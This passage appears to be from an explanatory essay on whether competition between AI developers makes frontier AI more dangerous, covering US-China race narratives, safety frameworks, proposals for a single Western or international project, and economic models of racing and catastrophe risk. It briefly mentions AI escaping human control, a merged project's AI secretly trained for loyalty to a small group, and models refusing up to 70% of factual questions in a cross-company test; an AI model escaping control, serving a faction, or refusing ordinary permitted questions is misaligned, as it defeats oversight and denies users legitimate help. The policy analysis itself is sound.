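With the original payoffs, a country does better by racing whether or not the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to winning because the loser could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. They also assign a lower value to both countries racing because that makes a catastrophe more likely.

With the revised numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they argue separately that cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back when it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race. In that game, American officials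 who persuade their government that China is racing can start a race that neither country wanted. Chinese officials who see the Americans speed up will then have better evidence that they need to race too.

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed a race to superintelligence. He concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

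Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples. As early as 2017, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

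*Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the usual reply, which is that China would race whatever the United States did. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and the heads of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. Governments can also hide their most important projects, so the absence of a public plan is limited evidence that no project exists. A state can even sign a treaty and then violate it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

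Both sides can be right, because one is describing the Chinese government's aims and the other Chinese companies' products. An American developer without domestic rivals would still face Chinese companies even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence. Those companies could take its foreign customers, and their models might be dangerous whatever their makers intended.

If the leader slowed down, how much of its lead it lost would depend on how fast Chinese companies advanced. Arbel and Tokson think the leader's progress speeds up its competitors, who read its published research, distill its models and see what works. If so, slowing down would also slow the competitors, and the leader would lose less of its lead than it feared. But Arbel and Tokson also point out that Chinese companies can make their own discoveries, especially in using computing power efficiently. Without a leader to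 follow, those companies would probably keep advancing, but more slowly, and nobody knows how much more slowly.

### What kind of absence would end the pressure

A leader can relax if it can see a challenger coming and respond in time. Gilbert compares such a leader to a sailing boat that only has to stop the others from passing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in some mathematical models of patent races, even a tiny lead lets a company behave like a monopolist, because its rivals know it would speed up if they came closer and so don't try. This deterrence works only if progress is predictable and visible. If a competitor could jump ahead with an unexpected discovery, the leader has to keep moving.

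Whether a sole developer needs to rush depends on whether it could respond to a newcomer before the newcomer caught up. Suppose a newcomer would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would need three months to notice the attempt and another four to finish its own next model. The leader could respond within seven months, so it would have up to five months to spare. If it needed nine months to notice, its response would take 13 months and come too late, so it would have to hurry now, even if nobody had started to compete.

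A developer that has no rivals for now is under less pressure to rush, but still under some. Its managers also need evidence that there are no rivals. This is as hard to get as evidence that Anthropic is well ahead, which is the condition for its promise to delay.

Verification would help, but it has to cover what a rival could build as well as what it has already built. Satellite photographs showed the missile gap did not exist, but American planners still prepared for missiles the Soviet Union might build later. For AI, inspectors might monitor large data centres and the supply of advanced chips, since a new competitor would need both. This would give the leader more warning, although *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for matching today's best models.

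If American developers merged, foreign developers could still continue as rivals. An agreement that also bound foreign developers, with inspections and enough warning of any breach, could remove most of the fear of being overtaken. Even then, the Manhattan Project suggests that curiosity, careers and the need to justify past spending could keep people hurrying.

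## The case that rivals make developers more careful

Rivals can also give a developer reasons to be careful. Developers compete for staff and customers who care about safety, and they look for faults in one another's models. A government that removed the rivals would remove these reasons too. It would also give the remaining developer all the computing power, so that developer could move faster than any could before, even if it felt less pressure to.

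### The race to the top

Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic partly on the idea that competition spreads good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In November 2026, he gave hiring as an example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

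Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is spurring two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". The trade-off may also be unnecessary, since Amodei concedes that a company can start a race to the top from behind, though with less force.

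Whether a careful leader does more good than harm depends on how much safer it makes the other companies and how much it speeds them up. Nobody has measured either. Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI is two years away, that it would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and that each year of safety research halves the risk. The risk would be 5% when it arrived. If the leader persuaded every company to adopt a practice that cut the remaining risk by a fifth, the risk would fall to 4%. But if the leader also made the AI arrive six months sooner, the risk would be 5.7%, higher than the 5% without the leader. With these numbers, the leader does more good than harm only if it speeds up the field by less than about four months.

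The best evidence that practices spread comes from companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and that some companies also built filters like its own to stop models from helping with biological weapons. GovAI counts 11 other companies that now have such frameworks, and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

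Competition was not the only reason for this. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Meta published it in February 2025, the deadline that it and other companies had accepted at an international summit in Seoul the previous May. The late adopters may have been responding to governments more than to anything their recruits said.

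Weaker promises can spread too. According to GovAI, Anthropic's October 2024 policy broadened an exception that let the company lower its precautions if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent precautions. OpenAI announced a similar exception six months later. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). We cannot tell whether the companies copied one another or responded separately to the same pressures, and the same is true when good practices spread.

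If the race to the top were strong, we would expect the least careful companies to catch up. The index, in which seven experts grade companies on safety, does not show this. Of the eight companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four scored lower, three scored the same and only Meta scored higher. The summer edition added two new measures, which may explain part of the decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns.

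Competition probably works best on faults that customers notice. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors need one too. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment (making AI behave as intended). But customers cannot easily see whether a company has tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons, and most victims of such a weapon would not be its customers.

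Researchers looking for a job can judge these hidden precautions better than customers can, so Amodei's point about hiring is important. His evidence comes from his own conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Still, some pressure from hiring seems likely, and a sole developer would face less of it because recruits would have no rival to join instead.

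### Scrutiny from rivals

Competitors have the expertise to find faults in a developer's work and a reason to publicise them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on weak tests to rule out that a model could do dangerous amounts of AI research. In summer 2025, the two companies tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models too willing to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

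Having several developers also helps regulators judge which safeguards are practical. If a sole developer said a safeguard was too expensive, a regulator would struggle to check. Anthropic says it introduced its filters against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost, which makes it harder for other companies to claim they can't afford them.

Much of the scrutiny comes from outside the industry, and a sole developer would still face it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks when companies change or violate their safety policies. The group reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. But outsiders depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. Only five of the nine companies in the safety index answered its survey, and a company with no competitors would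 have less to gain from appearing open.

A secret state project would disclose even less. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

The Soviet nuclear industry shows how a state monopoly can leave a known fault uncorrected. In 1983, engineers testing a new reactor in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods, which should have shut it down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other power stations and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986, when a reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl. The industry had no competitor to publicise the flaw or offer a safer design, but the country also had no free press or independent regulator, so the lack of competition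 was only part of the problem.

Customers can also punish a careless company by leaving it, if they have somewhere to go. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the developer bore $2 billion of the damage, partly in lost business. It tested for two months without a rival and not at all with one. But a sole developer would probably lose fewer customers after an accident, which changes how long it tests:

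| Cost of an accident to the sole developer | Saving from the first month of testing | Months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $80 million | 2 |
| $1 billion | $40 million | 1 |
| $500 million | $20 million | 0 |

Each month of delay still costs $30 million. In the last row, the developer rushes as much without a rival as it did with one, because removing the rival has lowered the cost of accidents as well as the cost of delay.

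Economists have measured how competition affects quality in other industries, but there is no comparable measure of how many customers would leave an AI developer after a serious accident. If customers had no rival to switch to, a government could penalize the developer through fines or legal liability instead. But it might hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on its only developer, especially if its own agencies relied on the company's models.

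### One project with everyone's computing power

A sole developer could devote a smaller share of its effort to speed and still move faster. Suppose three companies each have 100 units of computing power, and competition makes each use 90 to build stronger models and 10 for safety. If they merged, the new project could use half of its 300 units for safety and still have 150 for building stronger models, two-thirds more than any of the three did before. It would use less for stronger models than one of the old companies did only if more than 70% of its computing power went to safety or sat idle.

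Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The example is consistent with that, since the separate companies spend 90% of their compute on stronger models and the merged project spends 50%. But the merged project can put all of that 50% into a single model.

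The gain in speed would probably be smaller than two-thirds. Research does not usually go twice as fast with twice the computing power, and companies already learn from one another's releases. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. But it would not have to run the same experiment three times.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of a monopoly that innovated quickly. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the modern solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon founded information theory there. AT&T had little competition in telephone service, so it could pay for research that might take decades to earn anything. By the same reasoning, competition between AI developers might spread money across many projects and reduce the profits investors can hope for, which would slow progress. So far competition has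 not kept investors away, judging by the sums that Anthropic and OpenAI have raised.

AT&T was slower to sell products than to invent them. In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T shelved it because managers feared people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded. A sole AI developer might likewise hold products back while its research moved quickly.

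Bell Labs shows that a monopoly can do fast research, but not that monopoly makes research faster. Regulators let AT&T recover its research costs from telephone customers, an arrangement that most monopolies lack. AT&T also licensed the transistor to other companies, which developed many of the products that used it. We cannot know whether the same scientists would have achieved more at competing companies. The claim that a merged AI project would speed up is plausible, mainly because the merged companies would pool their compute, but no AI merger on this scale has tested it.

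### Should there be a single Western project?

The debate over merging the leading AI projects draws on these arguments. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The table gives their main considerations.

| | Why one project might be safer | Why it might not be |
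|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | It would have no Western competitors | Its own teams might race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause | China might also merge its projects, or try to slow the American one down |
| Theft of models | It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government | It would attract earlier and more serious attacks |
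| Concentrated power | Formal checks could limit what it did | Nobody else would have the same ability to expose abuses or offer an alternative |

If politicians created the project to beat China, they would also find it hard to justify a pause, even with a longer lead than any company had before.

Hadshar and Davidson find the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They fear that a small group could use the merged project's AI to take control of a country, or secretly train it to be loyal to them, and that few outside experts would be able to find out. Legal checks might prevent this, but a powerful enough project could ignore them. A company with competitors has to keep selling access to its best models to survive, which spreads the models' benefits more reliably than a promise to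 share them.

This danger is separate from haste. A single project could test every model patiently and still give its leaders far too much power. So even if removing rivals did slow AI development, a merger might still be a bad idea.

Hadshar and Davidson's guess also depends on judgements that other people dispute. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and they think governments could prevent the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Anyone who sees a greater danger or expects regulation to fail has more reason to favour a merger. Hadshar and Davidson also expected races to the top to offset some of the harm from competition, but this looks less likely because the leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause.

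### Time for a leader to be careful

People who want fewer competitors argue that a leader needs time to take precautions. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines safety work that takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer less than six months ahead would have to skip this work or lose the lead to someone less careful. The median lead at the frontier in recent years was about seven weeks. A close rival also makes it hard to adopt precautions that weaken a model, such as a control method that makes it much slower.

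As in Han and colleagues' model, more competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 10% chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that a leader who pauses voluntarily needs no new regulator to enforce the pause. If the danger is clear, the leader may also persuade its nearest competitor to stop. Bostrom worries that a monopolist might never end its pause, so the best arrangement might be a leader whose rivals are about a year behind, rather than a close race or a monopoly. Those rivals could still criticise the leader and hire its staff, although customers who needed the best model would have no alternative.

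In his 2025 proposal to let investors around the world buy shares in AI companies, Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. But he sees an advantage in having very few, because if one company refuses to sell a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead.

The philosopher William MacAskill would go further and create a temporary monopoly that several countries control. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that a monopoly would give its leaders "breathing space" to slow down when AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member countries would outlaw very large training runs outside the project, which would remove its nearest rivals instead of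 relying on a lead over them.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries, so an American government in a hurry could not release one by itself. Every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have a say in only a few decisions, which should limit bureaucracy and make the plan more acceptable to the United States.

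These rules would replace some of the scrutiny that rivals now provide, because each government would have its own reasons to watch the others. They would do less to replace customers' freedom to leave. The project would still face pressure from any country that stayed outside and kept building. MacAskill's draft treaty invites China to join, but its founding members are the United States and its allies.

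MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively. He worries about slow decisions and concentrated power. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise that would keep some competition. A central project would train and test the basic models, and private companies would compete to sell adapted versions. Customers could then leave a seller whose version was unreliable. But a dangerous flaw in the basic model would affect every seller's version, and no rival developer would have a model without the flaw.

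## How much of the speed models attribute to rivalry

Several economists have used mathematical models to work out how much of AI developers' speed comes from rivalry. Most of their numbers are invented, but the models show which facts about a real developer matter most.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three companies racing through the last stage of AI development. Gan calculates how much slower they would go if there were no prize for being first, or if each had to take account of the danger it creates for the others.

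### What a developer gains by waiting

Gan calls this last stage the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company divides its computing power among capability research (building stronger AI), safety research and serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months. A company that puts 50% of it into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into customers gets through the takeoff period in 18 months.

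The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and this part builds up every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model, which is dangerous however long the training takes. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75%. Gan took this figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats 75% as the top of a range.

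Safety research lowers both kinds of hazard. A year of it at the usual rate reduces the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. If a company slows its capability research, it spends more months exposed to each model, but it knows more about safety by the time it builds the next one. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra exposure raises it.

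A company that slows down by cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute finishes in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan measures the benefit of waiting by how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. At full speed, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The benefit shrinks as a company slows down, because less danger remains. The company therefore slows down until it would lose more than it gains from another month of delay.

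### When a racing company will wait

A company in the race accepts another month's delay if the hazard it would save is greater than

Nr + k(N − 1)p.

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- N is the number of companies, which is three.
- r is the discount rate, set at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
- k is how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership. Gan sets it at 0.075 for each month of lead, so a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
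- p is the prize as a share of everything the companies have at stake, set at one half. They keep the other half whoever wins.

The formula comes from comparing what one company gains and loses by waiting. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and each contributes a third of the hazard. A company that waits alone therefore removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together, but it bears the full loss from its own delay. Its profits arrive a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25%, and its chance of winning the prize falls, which loses it another k(N − 1)p/N, or 2.5%. It waits only if the hazard it removes alone is worth more than 2.75%, so the hazard all three would remove together has to be worth more than about 8.3%.

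That 8.3% has three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25 points and the contest effect contributes 7.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from the externality, because each company ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates. (This is harm to the other companies. The model leaves out harm to the public.)

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every company, at the level that maximises their combined profits. No company gains or loses a place in the race when all of them slow down together, and the rule takes account of all the danger. The companies then accept another month's delay whenever it removes more than 0.25% of hazard, which is 1/33 of the reduction they require when racing.

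### The contest effect's share of the danger

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the externality or both. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the second row.

| What pushes the companies, besides discounting | Hazard a month must save | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
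| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 points, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, removing the contest lowers the risk by only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%.

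The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Neither force alone would make the companies race at anything close to 50%.

The contest accounts for less of the gap when the technology is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, for an average of 44%.

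The number of companies also has a large effect. With two companies, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. Each extra company adds less risk than the last, so a merger that turned three companies into two would reduce the risk much less than one that left a single developer.

One company acting alone also achieves little. If it adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. If the prize were less valuable compared with what the rivals keep anyway, they might even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

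Spending more on safety lowers the risk, but the companies partly cancel the gain by going faster. If each puts 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, capability research rises to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

### Setting the number of developers to one

Gan's game is for two or more companies, and the paper does not discuss a lone developer, so setting N to 1 extends the model and is not one of Gan's results. With no competitors, k(N − 1)p is zero. There is also nobody else whose share of the danger the developer could ignore, so Nr becomes r, which leaves only the discount rate.

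A sole developer would then act as the three companies would under a common rule. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it would take 69 months and accept a 6% risk. This holds whether the contest explains 91% or 39% of the gap, because a merger removes both the contest and the externality between companies.

But the result depends on the developer's patience. Since it slows down until another month saves no more than r, each row of the previous table also describes a sole developer whose discount rate equals the figure in the second column:

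| Discount rate a month | Discount rate a year | Value today of $100 in a year | Risk a sole developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | About 3% | $97 | 6% |
| 0.75% | About 9% | $91 | 12% |
| 2.75% | About 33% | $72 | 33% |
| 8.3% | About 100% | $37 | 75% |

We can place some of the motives discussed earlier on this scale. A developer that cared only about the people who die before AI arrives would lose about 0.06% a month by waiting, so it would be even more patient than the developer in the first row. A chief executive who cared only about personally launching a successful AI, and who had a 10% chance of leaving the job each year, would lose about 0.9% a month and accept a little over 12%. Heavy debts could make the monthly loss much higher for a while.

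The answer also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks the technology is. The next table shows how impatient a sole developer would have to be to match the speed of the three racing companies.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Discount rate that leads to full speed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% a month (about 100% a year) |
| 25% | 1.7% a month (about 20% a year) |
| 10% | 0.63% a month (about 8% a year) |
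| 5% | 0.31% a month (about 4% a year) |

Companies often use a rate of around 10% a year to judge ordinary investments. At that rate, a sole developer would go at full speed if it believed the risk of doing so was below about 13%. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimate of catastrophic risk is between 5% and 10%, although those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff, which would raise them. Developers act on what they believe, so one with no rivals that wrongly thought the risk was 10% would still go at full speed, even if the actual risk was 75%.

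### How impatient could a merged company be?

How fast the companies race suggests how patient they are. In Gan's model, three companies that put 50% of their compute into capability research stop slowing down when another month would save 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, discounting and the externality together account for three times the discount rate. The discount rate can therefore be at most 2.75% a month, because more impatient companies would race even faster.

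So if the three merged, and the merged company was no more impatient than they had been, it would accept a risk of at most 33%. If the full-speed risk was 25%, the limit would be 8%. In both cases the merger would remove more than half of the danger, even if the companies had raced because of impatience rather than the prize.

This limit holds only if the model is right about why companies don't put more than half of their compute into research. A real company also needs compute to serve paying customers. Its managers might therefore be more impatient than their research spending suggests.

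A merger would have less effect if a new rival could enter the race. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, its best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% risk. A sole developer with the same discount rate and deadline would make the same choice. A merger would then lower the risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 if there were no other rivals.

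The model gives some reassurance that a merged project would not move faster just because it pooled compute. A patient sole developer with three times as much compute would devote a third as large a share of it to capability research and move at the same pace. Extra compute would speed it up only if it was already going as fast as its compute allowed.

### Models in which rivals make the danger irrelevant

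In most other models, a sole developer would be more careful than competing ones, but the reason varies. In the most extreme case, the size of a disaster has no effect on when rivals launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers that will both suffer if either one's AI goes wrong. Each would suffer the full harm of a disaster even if its rival launched first, so that harm cancels out when it compares going first with going second.

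Suppose that launching costs $100 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, that a disaster would cost each developer $10 trillion, and that the loser of the race gets nothing. In the race, a developer launches once the prize is worth about $111 billion, just enough to cover the launch cost on average. A developer with no rival would also count its own losses from a disaster, and would wait until the prize was worth about $1.2 trillion. Someone acting for both developers would count both developers' losses and wait until it was worth about $2.3 trillion.

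Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region", because a developer in that range launches even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger disaster widens the range, because it raises the value at which a lone developer would launch but doesn't change the value at which a racing developer would.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to rush, which it would not have without the rival. If its own AI would be safe 90% of the time and the rival's only 80%, going first lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 trillion to the developer, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless.

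The cancellation works only if the rival is about to launch anyway. If both developers would hold back, waiting avoids the disaster, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two countries decide before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also expects a leader to go back to weighing harms and benefits in the ordinary way if reliable monitoring shows that no rival can launch for a long time.

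Tan's comparison does not depend on discount rates. In this model, a sole developer is careful because it fears the disaster. But the model assumes that each developer bears its own losses. If most of the $10 trillion loss fell on other people, the sole developer would launch much sooner.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Besides the shift towards speed already mentioned, they find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, all of them race, even though each expects success to leave it worse off. In an interview published by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives a reason much like Tan's, which is that companies that stay out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway.

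More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Extra resources make AGI safer if there are few companies and more dangerous if the number is above the critical one. This supports having fewer, well-funded developers, and Dziuda suggests something similar.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one company's restraint can achieve. They find that if a company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's main example, rivals also slow down after one company makes a large cut, but by much less than that company does.

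### Models in which a sole developer still takes large risks

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far companies will push a dangerous technology rather than how fast. In their model, two companies advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further progress is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can keep earning profits safely. A company should continue as long as a little more progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the progress causes a disaster.

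Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rivals always go at least as far as a "monopolist", by which they mean a company whose rival is stuck at its starting level. The next table gives the total risk in two of their examples, calculated from their formulas. For comparison, it also shows the result of applying their stopping rule to a company that has the whole market to itself.

| | No rival at all | Rival stuck at the start | Two active rivals, at most |
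|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI lowers a company's production costs | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Better AI wins a larger share of a growing prize | 22% | 44% | 78% |

In the first example, a company with the whole market stops development at once. It already earns a comfortable profit, so lower costs would add too little profit to justify the danger, much as in Arrow's argument about monopolists. Even a weak rival would make it continue, and a strong one would have little further effect. In the second example, a company with no rival still accepts a 22% risk because progress increases the prize.

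These figures depend on numbers that Fudenberg and Koh chose as illustrations. But the comparison shows that a very long lead may not have the same effect as having no rival, because a company that is far ahead can still win customers from a weak competitor by improving.

In *Racing to Ruin*, patient and impatient developers take the technology equally far before stopping, because waiting does not make it any safer. In Gan's model, however, safety knowledge builds up over time, so a developer that can wait benefits from doing so.

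Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assumes that safety advances at its own steady pace. AI is dangerous only when it gets ahead of safety, and companies can change speed at any time. Suppose a sole developer's profits would grow by 20% for each year of full-speed progress, and safety advances half as fast as AI could. If the developer keeps level with safety, its profits grow by 10% a year without danger. Racing ahead adds another 10 percentage points of growth a year, so it is better than keeping level if the chance of disaster is below 10% a year.

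Two rivals would gain less if both raced, since each one's progress takes profits from the other. If a rival's progress costs a company half as much as its own progress earns it, racing adds only 5% a year, and both companies would be better off holding back at any risk above that. They may race anyway because neither can rely on the other to hold back. A sole developer avoids that problem, but it also keeps all the profit from speed, so it would willingly take some risks that two rivals would prefer to avoid.

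In this model, if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, a patient developer is more likely to hold back because it gives more weight to the greater danger later on.

### A planner who acts for everyone

A developer might take large risks even if it had no rivals and wanted only what was best for the public. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a planner who must decide how long to let AI speed up economic growth when AI might end human existence. In the main example, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones chose both figures for illustration.

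A year of life in the United States is worth about six times an average person's annual consumption. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore about as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so the planner goes ahead. As people become richer, they value each year of life more relative to further income. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

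When the planner stops depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, the planner continues for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction is one in three. If extra money loses its appeal somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%.

The result is also very sensitive to the level of risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12%, more than the 10% gain, and the planner does not use AI. Large risks can become acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because the gain is then in years of life rather than money.

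Jones's planner does not rush, if rushing means going faster than the public would want. But the risk the planner accepts ranges from none to one in three, so we can infer little about a developer's speed from its lack of rivals. The range also means that poor people could reasonably want faster progress than rich people, since a higher income would make more difference to their lives.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add the possibility that society can learn about a technology's dangers before using it everywhere. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage to society adopt it at the wrong pace, whether or not they are in a race.

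### What Gan had to assume

Gan's calculation is the only one of these that divides a race's speed into percentages. Its most important assumption is the strength of the contest, k, which is how much a month's lead improves a company's chance of commercial leadership. Nobody has measured this. Gan assumed that the three companies would put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose the value of k that would make them do so.

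The large role of the contest is partly a result of that method. Discounting and the externality can explain a requirement of only 0.75% a month, so the contest has to explain the rest of the 8.3%. Gan points this out and tries other values for how much a head start improves a company's odds. If the effect is half as large, the companies put 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as large, they put in 95% and the risk is 81%. When Gan varies other assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first closes 69% to 96% of the gap.

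The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the takeoff period. Gan (2026) covers part of this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Once a company finishes its capability research, it can use the freed compute to serve customers, which could raise the share of compute serving them from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay postpones that increase, so delay has a cost even for a company with no rival. The cost is small if the research chips are poorly suited to serving customers.

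But revenue could also slow a sole developer down. If the developer cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to almost nothing, it can immediately sell the freed compute to customers, although they will be using weaker models. Which effect is larger depends on how much more customers would pay for better models than for more use of the current ones.

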